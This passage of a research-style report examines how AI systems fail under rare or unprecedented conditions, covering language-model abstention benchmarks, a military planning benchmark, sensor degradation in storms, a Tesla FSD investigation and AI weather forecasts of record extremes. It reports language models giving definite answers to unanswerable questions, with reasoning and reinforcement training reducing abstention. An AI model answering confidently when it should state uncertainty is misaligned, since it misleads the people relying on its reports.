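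A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small language model classified the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was recall, the proportion of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from almost all in one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none in a set of medical cases. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less.

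Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, made models less likely to abstain from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. When they let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test. The written reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite.

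To find where the drop occurs, they also tested one family of models after each step of post-training. The early steps, which used example answers and human preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The last step, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument and is more direct evidence than their theorem, because the same model abstained less after a step that rewarded only correctness. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

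A system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, made both kinds of model abstain more often without making them refuse many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but it would be an easy precaution for the coastal adviser. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and the 24% figure is based on only two pairs.

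### How the models of 2026 compare

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) publishes a more current comparison, AA-Omniscience, based on about 6,000 difficult factual questions. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the company reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The company revised the test in between, so the 2025 and 2026 scores may not be fully comparable.

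The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so we can calculate how often a model was wrong and how often it abstained. The table shows these rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and for GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis tested in spring 2026. The last column shows the score with 9 points deducted for each wrong answer, the penalty that matches a 90% threshold.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Average points with a 9-point deduction |
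|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | −2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% | −1.5 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did better on every measure, but it still answered wrongly more than twice as often as it declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 65% accuracy, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions. With the larger deduction, both models in the table would have scored higher by abstaining every time. However, they were not answering under that rule, and might have abstained more if the instructions had stated it.

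Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. GPT-5.5's rate is 86% (37/43), although the model was wrong on only 37% of all questions. The lowest rate in the company's table, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

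These results show that leading models in 2026 still often answer when they should abstain. The benchmark records whether a model answered, not how confident it was, so the results do not measure calibration error. Its questions are also about established facts, so a model could do well on them and still fail to recognise a new kind of event.

### Military planning with missing or contradictory reports

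*WARBENCH* comes closer to the coastal case, though it tests planning rather than surveillance. It has 136 exercises based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In each, a model acts as a commander and writes a plan. Three language models then score the plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops. *WARBENCH* tested nine models in early 2026.

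To imitate incomplete intelligence, they deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in an exercise. To imitate conflicting intelligence, they replaced the same proportions of the tactical information with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. Every model received the same deletions and replacements. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, had these scores:

| Condition | Average score |
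|---|---|
| Complete reports | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

Contradictory information lowered performance much more than the same amount of missing information. The smallest Llama model's score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40% of the information was contradictory. The researchers read the plans and found that models tended to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. When more than 40% of the text was missing, models often only compared troop numbers, and they did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification.

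Some of this decline is unavoidable, since no planner can use missing information. Without scores from human officers given the same damaged reports, we cannot tell how much of the decline is a failure of the models. The scoring also gives no points for requesting more information, so a sensible request to wait could count as a bad plan. Three of the nine tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the judges. The published comparison with human experts covered legal judgements on 27 exercises.

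*WARBENCH* measured the quality of plans, compliance with the laws of war and the time each decision took, but not the models' confidence. It recorded no token probabilities, stated percentages or agreement between repeated plans, so its warning about "confidently flawed recommendations" rests on the researchers' reading of the text. Plans got worse when the models had less information, but the scores don't show whether the models' confidence also fell.

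One published exercise combines an attack with a severe dust storm, although the results are not broken down by weather. In the scenario, rebels have cut a supply road in a capital city, and visibility from the air is below 1.5 km. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that the storm had grounded its own side's helicopters, then proposed a false radio message to convince the rebels that those helicopters were about to attack. It described the plan as risky but "a sound bet". The researchers objected that the rebels would know such a strike was impossible in the storm.

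## What does extreme weather do to trained models?

In the *WARBENCH* exercise, the language model was given the dust storm as a line of text. A real storm distorts the data that cameras and radar send to the classifier. If it is stronger than any storm on record, it is also outside the training data of the AI models that some weather centres now use for forecasting. The coastal operator needs a good forecast to know when the sensors will be working outside their approved operating conditions.

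### How weather distorts each sensor's data

Fog droplets scatter visible light. Some of the light from a boat never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight takes its place, so the boat fades into grey. For an object seen against the horizon, the contrast at distance *d* is roughly:

contrast = original contrast × e^(−3*d*/*V*)

Here *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 2 km, a boat keeps 47% of its contrast at 500 m, 22% at 1 km and 5% at 2 km. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise. Rain and snow add streaks and specks, and a drop on the lens can blur the same part of every frame.

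A thermal camera records heat radiation, so it works in the dark. The wavelengths it uses, around 10 micrometres, pass through thin haze better than visible light. Thick fog still blocks them, because many of its droplets are about as large as the wavelength. Rain and spray also cool a boat's hull towards the temperature of the sea, which reduces the difference the camera measures.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a 3D point cloud. Fog droplets and snowflakes reflect part of each pulse, which adds false points near the sensor and removes real ones farther away. A classifier may then receive a scan of a boat with half its outline missing.

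Radar wavelengths are usually millimetres to centimetres long, so heavy rain affects them but fog has little effect. If a raindrop is much smaller than the wavelength λ, its echo is proportional to *D*⁶/λ⁴, where *D* is the drop's diameter. Doubling the diameter makes the echo 64 times stronger. Ships commonly carry radars with wavelengths of about 3 cm or 10 cm, and the same drop returns an echo about 120 times stronger at 3 cm than at 10 cm. Rain interferes less with the longer wavelength, but an antenna of the same size gives a coarser picture at that wavelength.

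Waves reflect radar too, and radar software often filters out this clutter by comparing each echo with the average around it. Suppose it reports only echoes at least ten times as strong as that average. In a calm sea with an average of 1, the threshold is 10, so the software reports a boat with an echo of 30. If a storm raises the average to 5, the threshold rises to 50 and the software discards the same boat's echo.

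Each sensor does worse than another in some conditions. Radar can follow a ship through fog that hides it from a camera, but on a clear day with a rough sea, the camera may see a small boat that the radar loses among echoes from the waves. Khan, Menouar and colleagues call for efficient, accurate and robust drone detection in *On the Detection of Unauthorized Drones*, and designers often combine sensors for this reason. Combining them helps less if one storm degrades them all at once.

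### From distorted data to a confident mistake

The effect on confidence depends partly on whether the weather removes detail from the data or adds patterns to it. Fog removes detail from a camera image, so it would probably cause the drift towards the training average that Kang and colleagues found. Rain and wave echoes add patterns to the radar data, which could make the model more confident in a wrong class. Both predictions for the coastal system are inferred from experiments on other kinds of data.

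The boat that the radar software discarded poses a different problem. It never becomes a track, so the classifier never receives it and gives no confidence figure. The operator sees an empty display, which looks the same whether the sea is empty or the radar cannot pick out small boats. The system would need a separate check on how well its sensors are working, because better calibration of the classifier would not help.

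### Do systems notice when they cannot see?

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has such a check. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added a system to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the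 crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the check in June 2024. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA was looking into six more crashes, and that the second stage of the investigation is required before the agency can seek a recall.

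That stage was still under way in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions the software cannot recognise and how long it takes to alert the driver in conditions it can recognise. The letter says the drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing the software, or that they themselves were responsible for stepping in. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

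NHTSA has raised concerns but has not ruled that FSD is defective. It selected these cases because a crash had occurred, so they cannot show how often the check works. The true number of crashes may be higher than the count, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made some hard to identify. The published findings do not include the software's confidence in what it detected. The conditions were glare, fog and airborne dust, which NHTSA calls relatively common, so a check that misses these could easily miss a rarer kind of interference during a severe storm.

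### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses each prediction as its next input. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

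Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI model of global weather, and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. They made five training sets from 1979 to 2015. The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. To remove strong cyclones, they deleted every snapshot of the atmosphere in which pressure in the relevant part of the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above.

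| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the complete set |
| No strong cyclones | 25% of snapshots, including all with a strong tropical cyclone | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Snapshots with strong cyclones there | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
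| None in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with strong cyclones there | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

The researchers trained five models on each set from different random starting weights, for a total of 25. They tested all the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that met their working definition of Category 5, which was a pressure in ERA5 below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran every model on each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

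One of these storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the first two sets in the table reached Category 5, about a day late. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then strengthen very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for the whole five-day forecast. The same happened across all 20 storms. Even when the starting data already contained a cyclone stronger than any tropical one in training, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. The random removal set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause.

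Sun and colleagues call these false negatives the worst type of error for important decisions, because the models forecast a moderate storm with "no signal" that the forecast was wrong. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on the complete data on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A check of the physics would have been little help, because both sets of models forecast winds and pressures that did not balance as they should within about 200 km of a strong cyclone's centre.

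The results are more encouraging when strong cyclones are removed from the training data for only one region. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many with pressures just as low. Different physical processes drive these storms, and their winds relate to pressure in a different way. To forecast strong tropical cyclones, the models needed training examples of storms that worked the same way.

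The researchers chose FourCastNet, an older model, because it was publicly available and took relatively little compute to retrain. They expect current models to have the same weakness because they learn in essentially the same way, but they did not test this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Geneva and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested several models on real record-breaking weather instead of deleting data. They divided the land surface outside Antarctica into a grid and counted a record whenever a value in 2020 went beyond the most extreme value for that grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records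 in neighbouring cells.

The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were usually more accurate across all weather than HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length, and the results for 2018 were similar. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local extreme. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they share training data.

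Scoring forecasts only when a record occurs ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could avoid ever missing a record by predicting one every day. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues added other tests, including one limited to cases in which both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

A follow-up study by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), had more mixed results. It compared HRES with three AI models on records from 2022, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

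| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

For every 100 wind records that occurred, HRES correctly forecast about 38 and raised about 62 false alarms. Aurora correctly forecast about 10 and raised between 5 and 6 false alarms. Which model is better depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. HRES scored best when the score counted only observed records. It scored worst on longer forecasts under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. An operator who must decide whether to bring in patrol boats before a storm would probably penalise a miss more heavily than a false alarm.

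Biegert and colleagues also assessed the information in the forecasts separately from their calibration. Most of the models had similar information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less, and the models' scores differed mainly because of calibration. An operator might therefore get more warnings from an AI model by reacting to forecasts somewhat below the record.

This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because "unprecedented" means something different in each study. A record for one grid cell in one month may be ordinary weather a few hundred kilometres away, and FourCastNet could learn about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. Sun and colleagues found the complete failure only after removing strong tropical cyclones everywhere in the world from the training data.

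### In what sense is a forecast over-confident?

Most of these models give a point forecast, a single figure without a probability. A forecast that turns out too low is not necessarily over-confident. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 20 m/s winds and a 30% chance of 40 m/s. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the mean, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 m/s, even if it has captured the risk of the stronger wind exactly. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing such models with HRES is therefore unfair, since HRES calculates one possible course of the weather and so can reach the extremes.

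The over-confidence can come from how people use a forecast. If wind forecasts are normally right to within 3 m/s, an operator may take a forecast of 26 m/s to mean 29 m/s at most. Zhang and colleagues' results show that such a margin is least reliable when the wind far exceeds the previous record, and nothing in the forecast indicates that the margin should be wider.

Over-confidence is easier to measure with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points or versions of a model. The share of forecasts that contain an event is used as its probability. Models trained without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee, and none reached Category 5. The forecasts therefore implied a zero probability of an intensity that Lee did reach. Part of this certainty came from the set-up, because Sun and colleagues had reduced the differences between starting conditions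 to a tenth of their original size.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models that produce a range of outcomes, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, using heat over land in 2022. This time the physics-based system was over-confident. In forecasts made three days ahead, heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as its probabilities implied, while both AI models were close to correct. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all of the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts made only 12 hours earlier.

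A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records that the ECMWF ensemble missed entirely to 9–16%, but it also made the ensemble predict records too often. The AI models' lead depended on the reference data. They lost much of it when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5, and regained it when the forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Even then, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

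Before these results appeared, Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar trouble with extrapolation. The models did better than they had suspected on record heat in 2022. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record. The cyclone experiment is therefore still the closest evidence of how AI models would handle a storm stronger than any before it.

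## Why is a coordinated incursion in a storm harder than either event alone?

The cyclone experiment changed only the strength of the storm. A coordinated incursion during a storm changes the weather, the number of hostile craft and their behaviour at the same time. There seems to be no published test of this combination, although armed forces and manufacturers may run such tests privately.

Published tests mostly vary one condition at a time. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five models on clear daytime road scenes, then tested them separately on fog, rain, snow and night. Each damaged clip in *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving videos, has only one kind of damage, although according to its documentation, real faults such as rain and a blocked lens often occur together. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) applies weather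 effects and other kinds of damage to different videos, so its results can't show how the two interact.

Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University argues in *Beyond the Sandbox*, an HSToday opinion column, that developers test many security systems in settings where "adversaries are scripted and edge cases are rare". The column includes no test data.

### Rare conditions multiply

Suppose 2% of the coastal system's 100,000 training tracks come from storms, 1% from intruders and 0.5% from craft acting as a coordinated group. The model then has 2,000, 1,000 and 500 examples of the three conditions. If the conditions are unrelated, the share of tracks that meet all three is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.005, or one in a million. The expected number of such tracks in the training set is 0.1, so there is probably no example. With ten times as much data, the developers could expect one.

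Researchers call the ability to handle such inputs compositional generalisation. Under the definition in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a small blue cube tests this ability only if small blue cubes had zero probability in training, though the model may have seen many small objects, blue objects and cubes.

Test sets have the same gaps. The fog images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses, so any result for buses in fog depends on very few examples.

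### Can models handle new combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on simple images whose properties they could control, such as digits in different colours. Two properties with three values each give nine combinations, and they trained the networks on six. Accuracy was close to 100% on those six, but accuracy at recognising the digit dropped by around 78% on the other three. The drop was much smaller for some properties, including at least one in each dataset that lost between 3% and 17%.

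In a harder version with only three of the nine combinations in training, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% even with four times as many images. Adding combinations helped far more than adding images. Once training covered over three quarters of the possible combinations in larger sets, accuracy on the unseen ones exceeded 90% for most datasets. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test images.

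Uselis and colleagues trace the improvement to how a network represents an image as a long list of numbers. In networks that generalised well, the list for a red square was close to the sum of the lists for "red" and "square". They proved that if this addition is exact, and values such as "red" and "square" are sufficiently distinct, a simple classifier trained on two combinations per value can get every other combination right. A storm may not fit this pattern well because it has no single effect for the network to add. It can hide a small boat's radar echo while leaving a large ship's almost unchanged.

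Two models trained on huge image collections, CLIP (images with captions) and DINO (images without labels), did better than the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, but neither was reliable on every property. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with strong evidence of the additive structure in CLIP and a related family, SigLIP. It also finds that models with more of this structure tend to handle new combinations better.

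Partial experience of a condition can make a model perform worse. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found cases in which a model did worse on a known class in a known setting, when it had not seen the two together, than in a setting it had never seen. If the same happened in the coastal system, adding storm recordings of birds and clutter but no intruders to the training data could make it worse at recognising intruders in storms, because the model might learn that stormy-looking tracks are always harmless.

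### When several kinds of damage coincide

Combinations of conditions also make the data harder to interpret. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images damaged in one of six ways, including blur, noise and inverted colours. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations. Accuracy was near its maximum for one kind of damage and well above chance for two, but rarely above chance for five or six.

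Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a heavily damaged picture contains less information. But inverting the colours and turning the picture by 90 degrees loses no information, and ordinary networks still fell short of their maximum on every pair. A network with a separate module for each kind of damage usually did better, but the researchers had to specify which kinds were present in each image, and an operator may not know this during a storm.

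*Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) gives a more realistic example, using road scenes. It reports the scores below for a standard object-detection model trained on clear days. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false detections.

| Conditions | Score | Share of clear-day score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50.2 | 100% |
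| Clear night | 31.2 | 62% |
| Rain at dusk | 26.0 | 52% |
| Rain at night | 12.1 | 24% |

If darkness and rain each reduced the score by a fixed proportion, the score for rain at night would be about 16, or 32% of the clear-day score (0.62 × 0.52, from the two middle rows). The actual score was lower, even though this estimate counts some of the darkness twice. The comparison is rough because the rain was synthetic and each row uses different scenes. *GIFT* (2026) also found that most of the methods it compared failed severely at night in rain. It did not test its own method on new conditions combined with new kinds of object, which would be closer to the coastal case.

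Training on damaged images can recover some of the lost accuracy. *SpaceDG* (2026) tested a model that answers spatial questions about images, using six realistic mixtures such as haze at long range. The model averaged 37.0% accuracy and a version trained on damaged images averaged 62.4%, though some of that gain may have come from practice with the questions. These experiments on damaged images didn't measure confidence, so they show that errors become more common under combinations but not how many of those errors would be confident.

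### Three sensors can repeat one mistake

Suppose a radar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera observe a boat in a storm, and each produces a reading that is ten times as likely to come from clutter as from a boat. If the odds were even beforehand, one reading makes them 10 to 1 in favour of clutter. Software that treats the sensors as independent multiplies the three ratios and gets 1,000 to 1, or 99.9% confidence that the boat is clutter.

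This is correct only if the sensors make mistakes independently. If the storm misleads all three whenever it misleads one, the second and third readings add no information. The odds remain 10 to 1, so the correct confidence is 10/11, or 91%. The sensors agree in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from their agreement which figure is right.

Shared mistakes have a large effect even when they are only some of each sensor's mistakes. For the table below, we assume that real clutter always looks like clutter and that each sensor mistakes a boat for clutter 10% of the time. The first column is the share of each sensor's mistakes that happen because something makes all three sensors wrong at once.

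| Shared mistakes | Odds in favour of clutter | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One tenth | 93 to 1 | 98.9% |
| Half | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| All | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

If even a tenth of the mistakes are shared, the object is about eleven times as likely to be a boat as the software calculates. A system that discards any track rated at least 99% likely to be clutter would discard this one, although the correct probability is just below 99%.

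To measure how many mistakes the sensors share, developers need recordings of boats in storms made by all three sensors at once. These recordings are scarce for the same reason that the training set has few examples of intruders in storms. The sensors' mistakes may look independent in moderate weather but become strongly related in a storm.

Thick fog can hinder both the ordinary and thermal cameras on Ukrainian drones, according to *Heavy fog is punishing Ukraine's drones in the key city of Pokrovsk*, a news report reposted by Briefly.

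### The false missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. According to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*, the system had misinterpreted sunlight passing through high-altitude clouds. Oko was not a trained model, but its error illustrates the problem of shared mistakes, because one unusual pattern of light produced five reports that might look like separate pieces of evidence.

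Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, judged it false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was the small number of missiles, because he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight on clouds would not affect radar in the same way, so radar was a more independent check than another satellite report. The check was limited at first, however, because radar would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later.

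Petrov doubted the 1983 missile alarm mainly because a group of five launches did not fit the kind of attack he expected, though any one of them might have looked plausible. His reasoning worked in that case, but it would fail against an opponent who did something new. A coastal officer who expects intruders to come alone could dismiss a real group for much the same reason.

In 1979, computer errors at several US military headquarters produced a warning of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The United States prepared its bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports showed that the alarm was false, according to an article held by the National Security Archive.

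### A storm can mask the unfamiliar tracks that matter

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it when the score passes a threshold. In an invented example, the scores of ordinary tracks are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of novel tracks have a mean of 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ordinary tracks and 91% of novel ones.

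A storm makes every track less like the training data. Suppose it moves the two means to 2 and 3.5. The operator can keep the threshold or raise it until the detector again flags only 5% of ordinary tracks.

| Conditions | Threshold | Ordinary tracks flagged | Novel tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate weather | 1.645 | 5% | 91% |
| Storm, same threshold | 1.645 | 64% | 97% |
| Storm, higher threshold | 3.645 | 5% | 44% |

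In a hypothetical set of 1,000 ordinary tracks and 12 novel ones, the detector flags about 50 ordinary tracks and 11 novel ones in moderate weather. With the same threshold in a storm, it flags nearly all the novel tracks, but also about 640 ordinary ones. Raising the threshold brings the false alarms back to 50, but the detector then catches only about five of the novel tracks.

The detector misses more novel tracks mainly because the gap between the means shrinks. If the storm had added 2 to both means, the higher threshold would still catch 91% of the novel tracks. But many detectors measure some kind of distance from the training data, and distances in different directions do not simply add up. If the storm moves a track two units in one direction and its novel behaviour moves it three units at right angles to that, the total distance is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. An ordinary track in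 the storm is at distance 2, so the gap between ordinary and novel tracks shrinks from 3 to 1.6, even though the novel behaviour is just as unusual as before.

The detector can be working correctly when it gives ordinary tracks a high score in a severe storm, because those tracks are unlike the training data. But the operator can't tell from the score alone whether the weather or the craft caused it.

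### Ordinary tracks can form an unusual group

A group can be unusual even if every member looks ordinary, which statisticians call a collective anomaly. The coastal model classifies each track separately, so it may correctly describe twelve boats' speeds and headings without detecting that all twelve turned towards the shore together. Better calibration for individual tracks would not add that information.

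Suppose there are 40 civil craft off the coast, and each has a 5% chance of turning towards the shore in any ten minutes. On average two will turn in that time, so a single boat turning is normal. If the boats act independently, the chance that at least twelve turn in the same ten minutes is about one in 2.7 million. With a check every ten minutes, this would happen by chance about once in 52 years.

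Software can look for collective anomalies in several ways:

- It can count events in each area and period and compare the count with the expected number.
- It can cluster tracks with similar timing, speed or direction, then score the cluster.
- A neural network can take all the tracks as one input and learn how they normally relate to each other.

All these methods need a description of normal group behaviour, and a storm changes what is normal. If bad weather raises each boat's chance of turning towards the shore to 30%, the expected number is 0.3 × 40 = 12. A count of 12, which was almost impossible on a calm day, is now average. A count that includes destinations might still separate boats heading for harbour from those heading for an empty beach, but only if the software has reliable data on where boats go in storms.

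Missing tracks also weaken the evidence. If the radar loses seven of the twelve boats among the waves, the software receives 33 tracks, five of which turn. At the calm-weather rate, five or more would turn by chance in about 2.3% of ten-minute periods, or roughly three times a day. Testing every possible group of tracks doesn't solve this, because the full 40 tracks contain about 5.6 billion different groups of twelve, and many would look unusual by chance.

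Ukrainian commander Dmytro Filatov said in Vilne Radio's *До 30 груп піхоти одночасно* (2026) that Russian infantry groups stayed the same size in fog, but there were up to five times as many of them. On some days his side could see 30 moving at once along its corps' sector. A system that checked only the size of each group would miss this increase. This is one officer's account of a battlefield, and he was not testing detection software.

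### An opponent can choose the moment

The one-in-a-million estimate depends on storms and coordinated incursions being unrelated. An opponent who waits for a storm makes the combination far more common than one would expect from the training data. Suppose the coastal system catches 90% of incursions in moderate weather and 30% in storms, and there are storms 2% of the time. It would catch about 89% of incursions if they came at random times (0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 30), but 30% if the opponent came only in storms.

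More data cannot remove all the uncertainty about what an opponent will do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI systems that support military decisions, compares predicting where an enemy will move to guessing an opponent's next choice in rock, paper, scissors. It recommends testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the systems perform badly.

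Reports from Ukraine in late 2025 show attackers using bad weather in this way. BBC's *Fog helps Russian forces push deeper into key Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk* describes troops entering the city openly on motorbikes and in civilian cars. A Ukrainian drone pilot said that fog had prevented aerial reconnaissance for several days and that drones would normally have destroyed such a column at once. His unit helped repel the attack, but because the fog left them without video, he was not sure whether they had hit the entire group.

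The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025) relays Ukrainian military reports of small groups advancing near Hulyaipole in weather that grounded drones. The institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025) describes an armoured assault in fog at Novopavlivka. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian volunteer, said that defenders detected it too late, though they still hit two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles. The institute also blames thinly held positions and artillery shortages, so fog was not the only reason for the Russian advances.

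Bad weather did not always favour the attackers. UNIAN's *Туман усилил активность врага под Покровском* quotes a mortar commander as saying that fog also hid Ukrainian supply runs and troop rotations. He recalled that in mid-December his side detected a vehicle column in bad weather early enough to stop it.

Defenders had adapted by the following year. *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian commanders look forward to fog every winter, but that Ukrainian forces had suitable drones ready when an attack came on 13 November 2026. *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті* (Axe, 2026) reports that fog halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights that day, but that drones with thermal cameras still found and struck the attackers. The fog was evidently not thick enough to block the cameras.

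These reports support the claim that opponents time attacks for weather that weakens surveillance. But the drones had human pilots and nobody recorded a model's confidence, so the reports cannot show whether a trained model would have given a confident all-clear.

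## How are extreme test cases chosen and generated?

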